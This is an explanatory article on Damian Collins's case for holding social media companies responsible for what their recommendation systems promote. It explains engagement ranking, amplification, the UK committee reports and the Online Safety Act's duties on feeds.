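# Damian Collins on algorithmic amplification and platform responsibility for recommendation systems

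## Background: Collins's role, how feeds are ranked, and the older law on platforms

Damian Collins is a British Conservative politician who argues that social media companies should be held responsible for what their recommendation systems promote, as well as for failing to remove what users post. A recommendation system is software that chooses and orders what a user sees, usually by predicting what that user will respond to. Collins sat in the House of Commons from 2010 to 2024. For much of the second half of that time, he worked on what the law should require of companies such as Facebook, first as an investigator, then as a reviewer of draft legislation, and briefly as a minister.

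### Collins's posts

Collins entered Parliament as MP for Folkestone and Hythe, in Kent, after a career that included nine years at the advertising agency M&C Saatchi. In October 2016 he became chair of the select committee that was soon renamed the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee (DCMS Committee), and held the post until Parliament dissolved in November 2019. A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs or peers that examines a government department or a subject. It can summon witnesses, demand documents and publish recommendations, but it cannot make law, and ministers can reject its proposals.

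The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee opened its inquiry into disinformation in September 2017, according to its summary, *Democracy is at risk from the relentless targeting of citizens with disinformation* (2019). The inquiry grew well beyond false news stories to cover political advertising, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica and Facebook's handling of personal data. By the time the committee published its final report, *Disinformation and 'fake news'* (2019), it had heard 73 witnesses and asked them more than 4,350 questions. For a session in November 2018, Collins and his colleagues invited parliamentarians from eight other countries to join them in questioning Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, refused three invitations, and Facebook sent a vice president, Richard Allan.

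In July 2021 Collins became chair of a second body, the Joint Committee of MPs and peers that examined the draft Online Safety Bill. The government had published the draft that May, and the committee had until 10 December to report, as UK Parliament announced in *Parliamentary super committee established to examine Online Safety Bill* (2021). Collins was later a junior minister in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, from 8 July to 27 October 2022, according to the government's biography, *Damian Collins*. His brief as *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for Tech and the Digital Economy* included online harms, which put him in charge of the Bill for less than four months. The Bill became the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, now enforces it.

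Collins lost his seat to Labour at the July 2024 general election. On 3 November 2026 he gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on how the Act is working, for *The Online Safety Act* (2026). He introduced himself as the former chair of both committees and "briefly Minister for the Bill".

### How an engagement-ranked feed works

Most large services rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning what they expect a user to do with a post, such as like, comment, share or keep watching. The companies that run them may also want advertising revenue and users who come back next month. But as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), those goals are little help in choosing what to show one person at one moment, because nobody can trace next month's revenue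 to a single post. Companies can measure engagement with every post immediately, so most large services use it as a stand-in for their longer-term goals.

The software starts by gathering candidates, the posts it could show. On X, formerly Twitter, these come from two places: the accounts a user follows, and a much larger pool of posts by strangers, as X explains in the notes to its published code. A model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this particular user is to respond in each of several ways. The software multiplies each estimate by a weight, a number that fixes how much that kind of response counts, and adds up the results:

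score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

Then it sorts the candidates by score, highest first.

In an invented example, the model predicts that a user has a 20% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For post B, the chances are 5% for a like and 4% for a comment. Which post ranks higher depends on the weights given to likes and comments.

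| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a like counts 1 and a comment 10 | Score if both count 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 20% | 1% | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21 |
| Post B | 5% | 4% | 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 | 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09 |

Post B ranks first with the first pair of weights, and post A ranks first with the second. The order flips when a comment counts five times as much as a like, where both posts score 0.25. The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in both cases, so the change in order comes entirely from the weights the company chose.

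X published its real weights in August 2026, along with the rest of its ranking code, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of that code, reports that X's model makes about sixty predictions for each post and that the system narrows a few thousand candidates to 35 posts. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and copying the link 20, while a report to the moderators had a weight of minus 234. These weights apply to the predicted chance of each action, not to a count of past actions. A post therefore drops in a user's feed when the model predicts that this user is likely to report it, however many likes it has. Some readers missed this and concluded, by dividing 234 by 0.5, that one report cancels 468 likes.

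In the August code, X adjusted scores after computing the sum. It cut the scores of posts from accounts the user didn't follow by a quarter, and it cut an author's second post in the same feed to 62.5% of its score so that no single author would fill the feed. These adjustments are choices, like the weights.

X changes the weights in its ranking code. *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of an earlier release, noted that the company had already revised the published weights once. The August 2026 weights have also changed. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Peter Mick, a commentator who follows X's releases, reported that by about the start of December a like counted 0.708 and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from 43.2 to 55.72. Both accounts are outsiders' readings, made with the help of AI, and outsiders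 cannot easily confirm that the company runs the code it publishes.

According to Narayanan, Facebook ranked posts by a weighted mix of likes, reactions, reshares and comments that it called "Meaningful Social Interactions". YouTube ranks videos by how long it expects someone to watch. Until 2012 it ranked them by how likely someone was to click, but it changed this because video makers responded with sexualised and misleading thumbnails. The episode illustrates how the choice of weights changes what people make, and that the results also depend on how people respond. Narayanan thinks most of the ills people blame on either "the algorithm" or human nature come from both together, and that researchers are not close to being able to separate the two.

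A negative story rises in a feed if the ranking model predicts responses that the company has weighted heavily, and it sinks if the model predicts enough of the responses that the company penalises. This supports a weaker claim than the one the DCMS Committee made in 2019, when it wrote that algorithms will "always" put negative stories first because companies depend on advertising and people share those stories more often. Researchers would need to measure each service separately to find out whether negative or harmful posts do better there.

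### What counts as amplification

The reach of a post is the number of people to whom a service shows it. Amplification is the extra reach that a recommendation system gives a post compared with a stated baseline, and is usually expressed as a ratio. For example, if 30 out of every 1,000 users with a ranked feed see a post, and 10 out of every 1,000 similar users see it in a chronological feed, the ratio is 30 to 10, and the ranked feed has amplified the post threefold. A ratio below one would mean that the ranking had reduced the post's reach.

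The amplification figure depends on the baseline, and no baseline is neutral. Narayanan notes that what people call a "chronological feed" usually includes posts that the accounts they follow have reshared. Twitter worked almost entirely this way until 2016, and posts could go viral there without any ranking, so the baseline already includes some of the spread that might be attributed to an algorithm. If the baseline left out reshared posts, perhaps only 5 in 1,000 users would see the hypothetical post, and the amplification would be sixfold even though the ranked feed had not changed. A chronological feed also favours people who post often and posts from the last hour.

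The ratio sometimes cannot be calculated for posts by strangers. A user who follows nobody connected with a post would never see it in a time-ordered feed, so the baseline is zero. Such posts are common. TikTok's main page consists largely of posts that the software picks without regard to whom the user follows, and Instagram and Facebook have moved in the same direction. On these services it makes more sense to compare one ranking with another, such as the current weights with last year's, than to look for an unranked feed.

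Small changes in how often a post is shown can also add up to large changes in its reach. Narayanan ran a simulation in which users pass a post along a network and the service lowers the chance that each of them sees it. A 10% cut in that chance made almost no difference to the post's final reach, but a 20% cut reduced it tenfold. He attaches no importance to the exact numbers, which come from a simplified model. Still, an amplification ratio taken from individual feeds on one day may be a poor measure of how much the ranking affected a post's final reach.

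### The older rule on hosts, and "platform or publisher"

The law Collins set out to change, which has no rules on ranking, came from the European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000. The UK put the directive into its own regulations in 2002 and kept them after leaving the EU. A company that stores material at a user's request, called a host, is generally not liable for that material, in damages or under criminal law, as long as it does not know the material is unlawful. Once it knows, it must quickly remove the material or block access to it to keep this protection. The directive also barred governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store.

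Under the rule, a company's liability depends on what it knew about a particular post and what it did next. Suppose someone posts a libel on Monday and 50,000 people see it by Wednesday. The victim complains on Thursday, and the company takes the post down that afternoon. The company is probably safe, and would be just as safe if only a dozen people had seen the post. On the face of the rule, it also makes no difference whether those 50,000 people went looking for the libel or saw it because a recommendation system put it at the top of their feeds.

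In 2011, in a case between L'Oréal and eBay, the European Court of Justice held that a site could lose the protection if it took an "active role", for instance by promoting particular offers for sale or improving how they appeared. That might have supported a similar argument about feeds. But in 2021, in a case about YouTube, the same court held that recommending videos to users according to their preferences does not by itself give a company knowledge of unlawful ones. The second ruling came too late to bind British courts, though they may take account of it. The protection is wider in the United States, where most of the companies are based. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of what its users post, and this generally applies even after someone complains.

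Rules of this kind existed for a good reason. No company can read millions of posts before they appear, and one that was liable for all of them would delete anything doubtful or stop taking posts from the public. The weakness of the rules is that they give a company some reason not to check what users post, because knowing about a post can make it liable.

This led to a long and rather unproductive dispute about whether social media companies are platforms or publishers. Publishers are responsible for what they publish. As a speaker reminded Parliament in a debate collected in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill*, the law holds an editor responsible for a newspaper's contents, and a broadcaster that carries illegal advertising can lose its licence. The companies preferred to call themselves platforms, more like the owner of a noticeboard than an editor. Their critics replied that the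 owner of a noticeboard does not rearrange it for each passer-by to keep that person looking. Both sides had a point. Somebody decides what goes at the top of a feed, as at a newspaper, but usually nobody at the company has read the item first. A law that treats every company as either a platform or a publisher has to ignore one of these facts.

The DCMS Committee tried to address this by proposing a third category of company, "not necessarily either a 'platform' or a 'publisher'", with tighter liabilities than a host. Sharon White, then Ofcom's chief executive, called the idea "very neat". The committee first made the proposal in 2018 and, after the government did not respond to it, repeated it in the final report. The proposal stayed fairly close to the older rule, though, because companies would have become liable for content "identified as harmful after it has been posted by users". Liability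 would still have depended on particular posts and what happened once someone had spotted them, rather than on whether the company's own software had spread them, which has since become the basis of Collins's argument.

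## Collins's case that companies should answer for what they promote

On 16 January 2024, Collins, in *Online Filter Bubbles* (2024), gave MPs the shortest version of his argument. Social media companies, he said, "do not write the content, but they do distribute it". Step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. Companies do not write what users post, but they choose which posts to promote, and to whom.
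2. They promote posts to hold people's attention, because attention brings in advertising revenue.
3. Promotion is therefore a business decision.
4. A company should answer for its business decisions when they harm people.
5. So companies should answer for the harm that their promotion causes.

Collins made most of this argument outright, calling promotion "a business decision for which they should be held to account". The part about harm comes from his other speeches, and the argument needs it because companies make many commercial choices that don't concern anyone else. In his *2022 Speech on the Online Safety Bill*, Collins told the Commons that posts on a page or channel that hardly anyone saw would do very little harm, and that the damage came from systems that found an audience for them. His main example was Molly Russell, who died at 14 after an algorithm, in his word, "pushed" self-harm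 material at her. The coroner named the effects of online content, along with depression, in his conclusion.

On this view, a post that does little harm once may do a lot if it and similar posts appear every night. Collins called this a "systems effect" when he chaired the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill. When he presented the committee's findings in a House of Commons debate on 13 January 2022 (*Draft Online Safety Bill Report*, 2022), he said Parliament was asking companies "to moderate their systems as well" as content. The responsibility he has in mind is closer to a bank's than to an editor's, since a bank that lets criminals launder money is held responsible for its poor checks but isn't treated as the author of the crime.

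Collins accepts that a company could run a service to which much of this argument would not apply. He described one in an early 2022 interview with the podcast presenter Neil Fairbrother (Fairbrother, in *Levelling Up and the Online Safety Bill*). If Facebook showed people only posts from accounts they followed, and added them to groups only after they accepted an invitation, they would have more control over what they saw. Because Facebook instead chooses the posts and their order, Collins held it "absolutely liable for the user experience".

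He added that YouTube selects and plays roughly 70% of what its users watch, without their searching for it. Guillaume Chaslot, who once worked on YouTube's recommendation system, gave similar evidence to the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill in October 2021, as part of its *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021). But Chaslot said that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of views, which presumably includes videos people picked from a list of suggestions.

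Two other witnesses at that session disagreed about how much of a post's reach is the company's doing. Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, said that people also spread posts by sharing them with friends, who share them again. Laura Edelson, a researcher at New York University, replied that sharing a post only makes the software more likely to show it to a friend. Edelson's point helps Collins because it means the company makes the final decision about what appears. DiResta's still matters because the company is not the only cause of a post's reach.

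Collins tends to overlook the user's part in what gets recommended. He told Fairbrother that when somebody who has engaged with conspiracy theories sees more of them, "That's not a decision the user has made". But it is partly the user's decision, because the user chose to watch the first video, which the company then chose to treat as a request for more.

Collins (2022) also argued in *Keynote Speech*, an address he gave in Berlin that December, that companies must already have monitored anything they recommend. If so, they could lose their legal protection as hosts. But software can predict how likely a user is to like a post without working out whether the post is lawful, and the European Court of Justice had rejected much the same argument in the YouTube case the year before. Collins does not need this argument, because a company can have poor safeguards even if it didn't know about a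 particular post, just as a bank can have poor checks whether or not anyone there knew about a money launderer.

### "Freedom of reach"

Collins answers people who fear for free speech by saying that "Freedom of speech is not the same as freedom of reach". He used those words in *Proper regulation won't suppress freedom of speech online*, a CapX article published on the day of his January 2022 speech, and used nearly the same words in Berlin.

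The idea was already a few years old. In 2018 DiResta published an essay in Wired called "Free Speech Is Not the Same As Free Reach" (listed in *Writing*). That October, the Berkman Klein Center's *Algorithmic Megaphones and Free Speech* (2018) highlighted her later article on whether a right to speak is a right to reach millions of people. She gave evidence to Collins's committee three months before his CapX article, though he may well have met the phrase elsewhere. A speaker in the Online Safety Bill debates also used the phrase to argue that fewer people should see YouTube videos praising men who had murdered women (reproduced by Parallel Parliament).

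The best-known user of the slogan is Twitter, now called X. Collins noted in Berlin that Elon Musk, its new owner, seemed to be embracing the idea. On 17 April 2023 the company adopted the slogan as its "enforcement philosophy" in *Freedom of Speech, Not Reach*, and said it would make some posts that broke its rules harder to find. SiliconANGLE's *Twitter will start labeling tweets that have been restricted for hateful speech* (2023) called this shadowbanning, which usually means hiding someone's posts without telling them, though Twitter would now label the posts. The policy first applied to hateful conduct. By July the company had limited the reach of 700,000 posts, according to PhoneArena's *Twitter limited the reach of 700,000 tweets since April* (2023).

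Twitter and Collins used the same words to mean different things. Twitter wrote the rules, decided which posts broke them and then reduced their reach. Collins wants a regulator to be able to ask why the company was promoting such posts in the first place.

The slogan helps Collins answer an objection, but it gives no reason to regulate anyone. If nobody has a right to a large audience, a company does not wrong its users by declining to provide one. Collins compares this to a newspaper, which does not have to print everything people send it. But an editor who rejects a letter does so freely, which is different from a regulator telling editors which letters to reject. *Amplified Speech*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, adds that there must surely be a right to speak to other people, and that American free-speech law barely addresses amplification. Collins still has to show that promotion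 does harm, and he relies mostly on evidence from inside Facebook to do so.

### The Facebook groups figure

In his January 2022 speech, Collins cited a study "commissioned by Facebook" and said it showed that over 60% of people who joined groups with extremist content did so on the platform's active recommendation.

The figure comes from *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, a Wall Street Journal report by Horwitz and Seetharaman (26 May 2020). They described an internal presentation from 2016 that named Monica Lee, a Facebook researcher and sociologist, as its author. Lee had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups, most of them private or secret. The presentation included the sentence "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". Most of this activity came from two features, "Groups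 You Should Join" and "Discover".

Collins's version is close to this but not exact. Lee counted joins, and one person can join several groups, so 64% of joins need not mean 64% of people. In January 2022 Collins also left out the date and the country, although he gave both in Berlin. In testimony to the US Congress, Kornbluh (2021) kept the date but left out Germany, and gave the figure just after a sentence about American political groups. The 64% probably covers Germany alone, but the sentence refers to "all" such joins. Other employees told the Journal that the problem was not unique to Germany or to groups.

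This is good evidence for part of Collins's argument, because it is hard to blame users alone for the growth of these groups. A researcher inside the company wrote that "Our recommendation systems grow the problem" and concluded that its suggestions were bringing the groups most of their new members.

However, the 64% figure does not show that the software favoured extremist groups over others. To establish that, we would need to know what share of joins to all groups came from recommendations. If the share was also 64% for gardening groups, Facebook was treating extremist groups like any others, which is a different failing. We would also need to know how many people would have found the extremist groups anyway, through a search or a friend. Horwitz and Seetharaman gave no total for the joins, so the 64% could mean a few thousand or a few million. The figure is also weak evidence about what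 feeds promote because, as DiResta told Collins's committee, suggesting a group is a separate process from ranking a feed.

The 64% figure is also old. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president for integrity, replied to the Journal the next day (Rosen (2020), in *Investments to Fight Polarization*). He did not mention the figure, but he said that Facebook no longer recommended groups that repeatedly broke its rules or shared posts that fact-checkers had rated false. But that August, Facebook's data scientists warned executives that misinformation and calls to violence filled most of its top "civic" groups, according to a Wall Street Journal article that a congressional committee reprinted in 2023. The warning was about the groups' content and does not show how many members had joined through a recommendation.

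### The ranking changes of 2020

In his 2024 speech, Collins cited the 2020 US presidential election as one of his clearest examples. Under pressure, he said, the platforms gave trusted news sources more prominence and downgraded "civic groups". Disinformation and engagement both fell. Facebook reversed the change after the election, and Collins called that reversal "a contributing factor" in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

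There is good support for some kind of reversal. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had made internal documents public, gave evidence on 25 October 2021 in another session of the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill's *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021). She said that after the election Facebook had turned off its "break-glass" measures, emergency settings that slowed the spread of posts in a crisis. Facebook said it had done so because it did not believe in censorship. Haugen replied that the measures mostly had nothing to do with the content of posts. One, for example, determined whether the system multiplied the reach of live video by 60 or by 600.

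This fits the first step of Collins's argument well, because a company that can turn a setting down for an election and back up afterwards is choosing that setting. However, Haugen's account of the measures does not confirm what Collins said about news sources.

Collins also seems to have been wrong to describe the civic groups as "the friends and family groups". "Civic" appears to have been Facebook's label for groups about politics, which are different from posts by friends and family. Facebook had moved those posts ahead of news in 2018, partly, according to Rosen, to reduce divisive material. Haugen wanted people to see more of them, and told the committee that people who see more from family and friends get less hateful and divisive content "for free". If Collins's description were right, the remedy would be to show people less of what their friends post, nearly the opposite of what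 his own witness recommended.

His claim about the Capitol is much harder to support, and he offered no evidence for it in the speech. The order of events is consistent with it, and Facebook acted as if its settings mattered. It tightened its controls on groups after the riot and, The Wall Street Journal later reported, considered ending all recommendations of political content but did not do so. But Facebook could have taken precautions even if its settings had not caused the riot. To test the claim, someone would have to work out what the rioters would have seen with the emergency settings left on, and whether that would have kept any of them at home.

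### What Haugen's evidence adds

Haugen's wider complaint was that ranking by engagement amplifies divisive and extreme content and concentrates it, so that a minority of users see a great deal of it, while the typical person's experience of Facebook was, she said, "pretty good". Facebook relied on AI to remove the worst posts before the ranking could spread them, but by the figures she had seen, it caught only 3% to 5% of hate speech. The company's published figure of 97% covered only the hate speech it had removed, and was the share of that found by software rather than by users.

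Collins asked the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen whether the company was making hate worse, and she answered "Unquestionably". Three months later he told MPs that companies like Facebook "may not have invented hate but they are driving hate".

Some of Haugen's evidence was firmer than the rest. She had worked on ranking at Pinterest and on civic misinformation at Facebook, and much of what she said came from Facebook's own research. But she was speaking from memory when she said that about 60% of the content in the news feed came from groups. When Collins raised the finding about extremist groups, she could not tell him whether Facebook had a plan to deal with it.

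She also said that Facebook had never set out to promote divisive content but did so as a side effect of other choices. When another committee member pressed her to call the company malevolent, she preferred "negligent". Collins then asked what she would say of someone who did harm without meaning to, heard about it and carried on. That is probably the best form of his argument, because it requires only that a company knew what its system was doing and kept it running, even if it meant no harm.

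The documents that Horwitz and Seetharaman saw support the same conclusion. A 2018 slide warned Facebook's executives that its algorithms "exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". Staff proposed reducing the spread of posts favoured by a small number of hyperactive users. Mark Zuckerberg told them to go ahead but to cut the weighting by 80%.

The same documents make it harder to explain all of Facebook's decisions by advertising. Staff did warn that some of their proposals might reduce engagement, and Haugen said the company would not accept sessions even 1% shorter. But Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, objected that efforts to make conversations more civil were "paternalistic", and he worried about publishers who simply had enthusiastic followers. He and others also feared that some changes would hurt conservatives most. Rosen complained that the Journal had ignored dozens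 of changes that Facebook did make, sometimes at a cost to its revenue. Collins can probably concede most of this, because a company that keeps a harmful setting for fear of looking biased has still made a decision about its own product.

### Why he does not want balanced feeds

The 2024 debate was partly about filter bubbles, the idea that people online see only what they already agree with. John Penrose, the Conservative MP who had secured the debate, raised the idea of borrowing from the broadcasting code, which requires British broadcasters to treat politics impartially. Collins was doubtful. He said that Parliament had wanted balance from broadcasters when there were very few of them, and that viewers did not necessarily know what they would get because the channel chose the programmes.

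Collins called social media "the ultimate narrowcast media", meaning that each person gets a selection made for them alone. He saw nothing wrong with people having preferences, as they do when they buy a newspaper. He imagined the Democratic Unionist MP Jim Shannon watching Ian Paisley's church services on YouTube and being told that he had had enough for the week and would now see the Sinn Féin party conference. Collins did not want "that kind of interference".

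His point about numbers is weaker than his point about preferences. A handful of companies run the largest feeds, and Collins himself has complained that so few firms dominate digital markets. Still, one feed can carry thousands of sources, which a television channel in the 1950s could not. He also did not mention the practical difficulty that a regulator can watch a channel but would have to check balance separately in millions of feeds.

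The harder problem is that software serves churchgoers and conspiracy theorists in the same way, by finding more of what each has watched. Collins wants companies to answer only for what they recommend to the conspiracy theorist, so he has to say which content is harmful, even though his argument is about systems. His test in 2022 was fairly clear, because the duties would rest on existing criminal offences and some new ones. In a speech that Parallel Parliament reproduces, he said that a company's active promotion of content covered by those offences should itself be an offence. By 2024 he wanted Ofcom to hold companies to account for promoting "known sources of conspiracy theories and disinformation", although a good deal of that content is legal.

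He has also asked for limits on what companies take down. In January 2022 he told MPs that the regulator should be able to step in when a company removed posts that had "every right to be there". In his CapX article, he wrote that protecting free speech should be one of the regulator's core objectives, and that companies should generally presume that news organisations' content will stay up. These safeguards deal with removal and would do little for someone whose lawful post stays up but reaches almost nobody, since in Collins's view that person has lost nothing they had a right to.

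## What his committees recommended and what became law

### The DCMS Committee's proposals, 2018 and 2019

The DCMS Committee first proposed auditing algorithms in its interim report of July 2018. It argued that somebody should examine technology companies' algorithms and security much as accountants examine their finances, and that the government should give a public body the power to do so. But accountants check a company's books against accounting standards, and in 2018 nobody had written any standards for a feed, so an auditor would have had no basis for passing or failing Facebook's ranking code.

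The final report of February 2019 partly filled the gap. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee asked for a compulsory code of ethics, written by technical experts and overseen by an independent regulator, setting down "what is and is not acceptable on social media". The regulator would be able to take companies to court for failing to act against harmful or illegal content, with large fines if they lost. It would also have access to their algorithms and could demand any information relevant to its inquiries. A levy on the companies would pay for this.

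This was mostly a plan for policing content. The committee modelled it on Ofcom's Broadcasting Code and devoted one sentence to access to algorithms. It wanted companies to act against the "distribution" of harmful material but proposed no separate rule about promoting such material.

The government took up much of the plan in its Online Harms White Paper of April 2019, which proposed a regulator, codes of practice and a power to demand information about how algorithms select content. The paper also proposed a duty of care, which would legally require companies to take reasonable steps to keep users safe, instead of the committee's third category of company, between platform and publisher.

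The Online Safety Act follows that approach by leaving the older law on hosts in place and adding duties for any service on which people can come across what other users post. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, the internet lawyer Graham Smith (2026) cites government estimates that this covers 100,000 providers worldwide and 25,000 in the UK, 80% of them with fewer than ten staff. Parliament therefore created something like the new category the committee wanted, but a company falls into it by carrying users' posts, whether or not its software recommends them.

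### The Joint Committee's proposals, 2021

In the Joint Committee's December 2021 report, Collins and his colleagues made recommendations much closer to his present argument. They wanted companies to "identify and mitigate the risk of reasonably foreseeable harm" from how their services were designed and run, including harm that algorithms might do. They also wanted Ofcom to write a compulsory code on "safety by design", which means building a service so that harm is less likely. Some of the design rules would apply whatever a post said. For example, a limit on how many times people can forward a message slows a false story without anyone having to decide that it is false.

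Ministers said in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the Report of the Joint Committee* (March 2022) that they had adopted 66 of the committee's recommendations. One was that the Bill should cover activity as well as content. Ministers thought the draft already did this, because nearly everything people do online involves content, but they changed the wording to make this clear. The safety duties in the Act apply to how a company designs and operates its service as well as to what is on it. Collins's argument depends on this, because ranking a feed is something the company does, not a feature of any one post.

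Ministers were less receptive to safety by design. They agreed with the committee's objectives but refused to build the regime on them, because they thought this would give Ofcom unprecedented power and leave companies unsure what the law required. The committee also wanted legislation against disinformation intended to disrupt elections. Ministers agreed that such disinformation was dangerous, but pointed to the Elections Bill and to government teams already working on the problem.

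They also refused to make Ofcom's codes binding, because they saw no obvious precedent and thought a company should be free to protect its users in another way if it worked as well. But they strengthened the rules on recording and justifying any alternative. According to a later government memorandum, *Shared EM to for Crisis Response Measures*, the result is that a company need not follow a code, but one that follows every relevant measure counts as having complied with the law.

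The protection for companies that follow a code has probably mattered more than the freedom to ignore one. Binding codes would have removed that freedom, but a company could still have followed every measure in a weak code while its feed kept recommending the same things.

The committee wanted the largest and riskiest companies to pay for a yearly independent audit of their algorithms' effects and their risk assessments. Ofcom would review these audits and could carry out its own. Parliament gave Ofcom the power to carry out audits but did not require companies to commission them every year. The European Union's Digital Services Act does require yearly audits for the largest platforms.

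Parliament also did not adopt the committee's proposal that users should be able to sue companies for failing in their duties. Someone harmed by a feed has to sue under older law, such as negligence, or hope that Ofcom acts. The Act does, however, make companies tell users that they can sue for breach of contract if a company removes their posts in breach of its own terms. A person whose post was removed therefore has a clearer route to court than a person harmed by a post the company promoted.

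### The adult duties that the government dropped

Clause 11 of the draft Bill covered content that is legal but likely to harm some of the adults who see it. It would have required the largest companies to state how they treated such content and to act accordingly. It would not have required them to remove any of it.

The Joint Committee wanted to replace this clause with a duty to reduce foreseeable risks from particular kinds of activity. It would define these by reference to existing offences or to other grounds on which the law already allows limits on speech. Those grounds were fairly broad, and the committee's examples included disinformation that endangers public health and material that promotes self-harm or eating disorders.

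Ministers at first kept the clause but limited it to kinds of harmful content that they would list. The government removed the duties in November 2022, the month after Collins stopped being a minister. For adults, the Act requires the largest services, known as Category 1, to apply their own terms consistently and to offer tools for avoiding some kinds of legal content. According to LexBlog's *UK online safety update* (2026), Ofcom suggests in its draft code controls that keep such content out of a user's feed, blur it or put a warning on it. These were still proposals in July 2026, nearly three years after the Act passed.

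This makes it hard for Ofcom to act on Collins's 2024 request about conspiracy theories and disinformation. The Act covers criminal disinformation, such as covert interference by a foreign state. But a company may recommend a lawful conspiracy theory to adults as often as it likes, as long as its own terms allow it. The committee's replacement for clause 11 might at least have covered false claims about health.

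### What the Act requires of a feed

Every company covered by the Act must assess the risk that people will come across illegal content on its service, taking into account its algorithms and how easily, quickly and widely posts can spread. Section 10 requires proportionate measures in the design or operation of the service to prevent people from encountering "priority" illegal content. This is content connected with offences listed in the Act, including terrorism, child sexual abuse and encouraging suicide. A company must also remove any illegal content swiftly once it knows about it, whether or not the offence is listed.

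The duties to children go further because they cover legal material too. If children are likely to use a service, the company must run systems designed to prevent them from encountering pornography or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Much of what reached Molly Russell would now fall under this duty, whether or not anyone had reported it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

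Ofcom also has the access to algorithms that the DCMS Committee wanted in 2019. It has several powers to find out what a recommendation system is doing:

| Power | What Ofcom can require | Possible use on a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Information notice | Documents, data and explanations, or a live view of an algorithm at work, including during a test that Ofcom specifies | Obtain the weights and the results of past experiments, or watch what the system recommends to a test account |
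| Skilled-person report | A report by an outside expert, at the company's expense | Have a specialist measure how a change in ranking affected what children saw |
| Audit notice | Access to premises and documents, and explanations from staff | Check that the company runs the system it has described |

Ignoring an information notice can be a crime. Ministers had planned to delay the criminal penalties, but after the Joint Committee's report they agreed to introduce them soon after the Bill became law.

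An audit would probably start with what the system is designed to achieve and the weights it uses. These can reverse the order of two posts, but they don't show how much harmful material people see. The company's internal tests are more useful for that. Suppose a company tries new weights on a million users and keeps another million on the old ones. Under the old weights, 40 in every million views are of posts that moderators later remove as illegal. Under the new weights, that figure rises by half, to 60, and people spend 2% longer in the app. The auditor would want to know who saw that result and whether the company adopted the new weights anyway.

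Auditors can use test accounts to check a company's own figures. An auditor might open an account as a 13-year-old, watch a few dieting videos and count what the feed recommends over the next hour. A few test accounts cannot represent millions of real children, and a software script does not get bored or upset. But if self-harm material appears within minutes and the company's risk assessment rates that risk as low, the auditor has reason to question the company about it.

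### Ofcom's codes and what has changed so far

The first codes on illegal content took effect in March 2025. Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* includes a modest measure on recommendation systems. Ofcom asks riskier services that already test changes to their feeds to collect safety data during those tests, much as in the example above. The measure does not apply to companies that run no such tests, and it sets no level of exposure at which a company must abandon a change.

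The children's code, in force since July 2025, is more direct. Where the risk is high enough, companies should keep pornography, suicide, self-harm and eating disorder material out of children's recommendation feeds, and give less prominence to content such as violence and bullying. Ofcom is therefore regulating what the software promotes as well as what stays on the service.

The Act's effect is hard to see so far. In May 2026, Ofcom published evidence that nearly three-quarters of children aged 11 to 17 had seen harmful content online, with little change since the Act came into effect, according to a news article reproduced in APDC's *TikTok, YouTube resist changes amid UK child safety push* (2026). When Collins gave evidence that November, Baroness Keeley, chair of the Communications and Digital Committee, cited a recent Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure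 nine months after the children's duties began.

That is disappointing, but it is not a clean test of the rules on feeds, because children also see harmful content in private messages and through searches. The former Culture Secretary Jeremy Wright, giving evidence alongside Collins, suggested that the harms may be multiplying while regulators try to keep up. Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law whose work helped to shape the duty of care, thought the regime was difficult to judge while enforcement was only beginning. Both have a stake in the Act, as Wright admitted about himself. But they are right that comparing a figure from before with one from after cannot show what would have happened without the law.

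Companies' responses to Ofcom's requests provide more direct evidence about feeds. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *TikTok, YouTube face extra scrutiny from UK's Ofcom over child safeguards brushoff* that TikTok and YouTube refused to make significant changes to the systems that choose what children see. Ofcom placed both under closer supervision and was also questioning Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, about the safety of its feeds. Companies did accept other requests. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom says major platforms will introduce new child safety measures*, Snap agreed to stop adult strangers from contacting children by default, Roblox to extend parental controls over chat, and Meta to add privacy settings for teenagers.

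Companies agreed to change who can contact a child more readily than what the feed shows. This fits Collins's view that ranking is a business decision they are reluctant to give up, though a contact setting is also easier to change than a ranking model. The refusal doesn't prove that TikTok or YouTube broke the law, since either may already be following all the relevant measures in the code.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the companies take recommendation seriously in their own risk assessments. Howse (2026), in *UK's Ofcom faces info demand; Children's Commissioner criticizes impact of OSA*, reports that Ofcom refused to give the Children's Commissioner for England, Rachel de Souza, the platforms' assessments of the risks to children, and that by September 2026 she was planning to use her legal powers to get them. The Joint Committee wanted yearly independent audits, which would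 have let someone outside both Ofcom and the companies see these documents.

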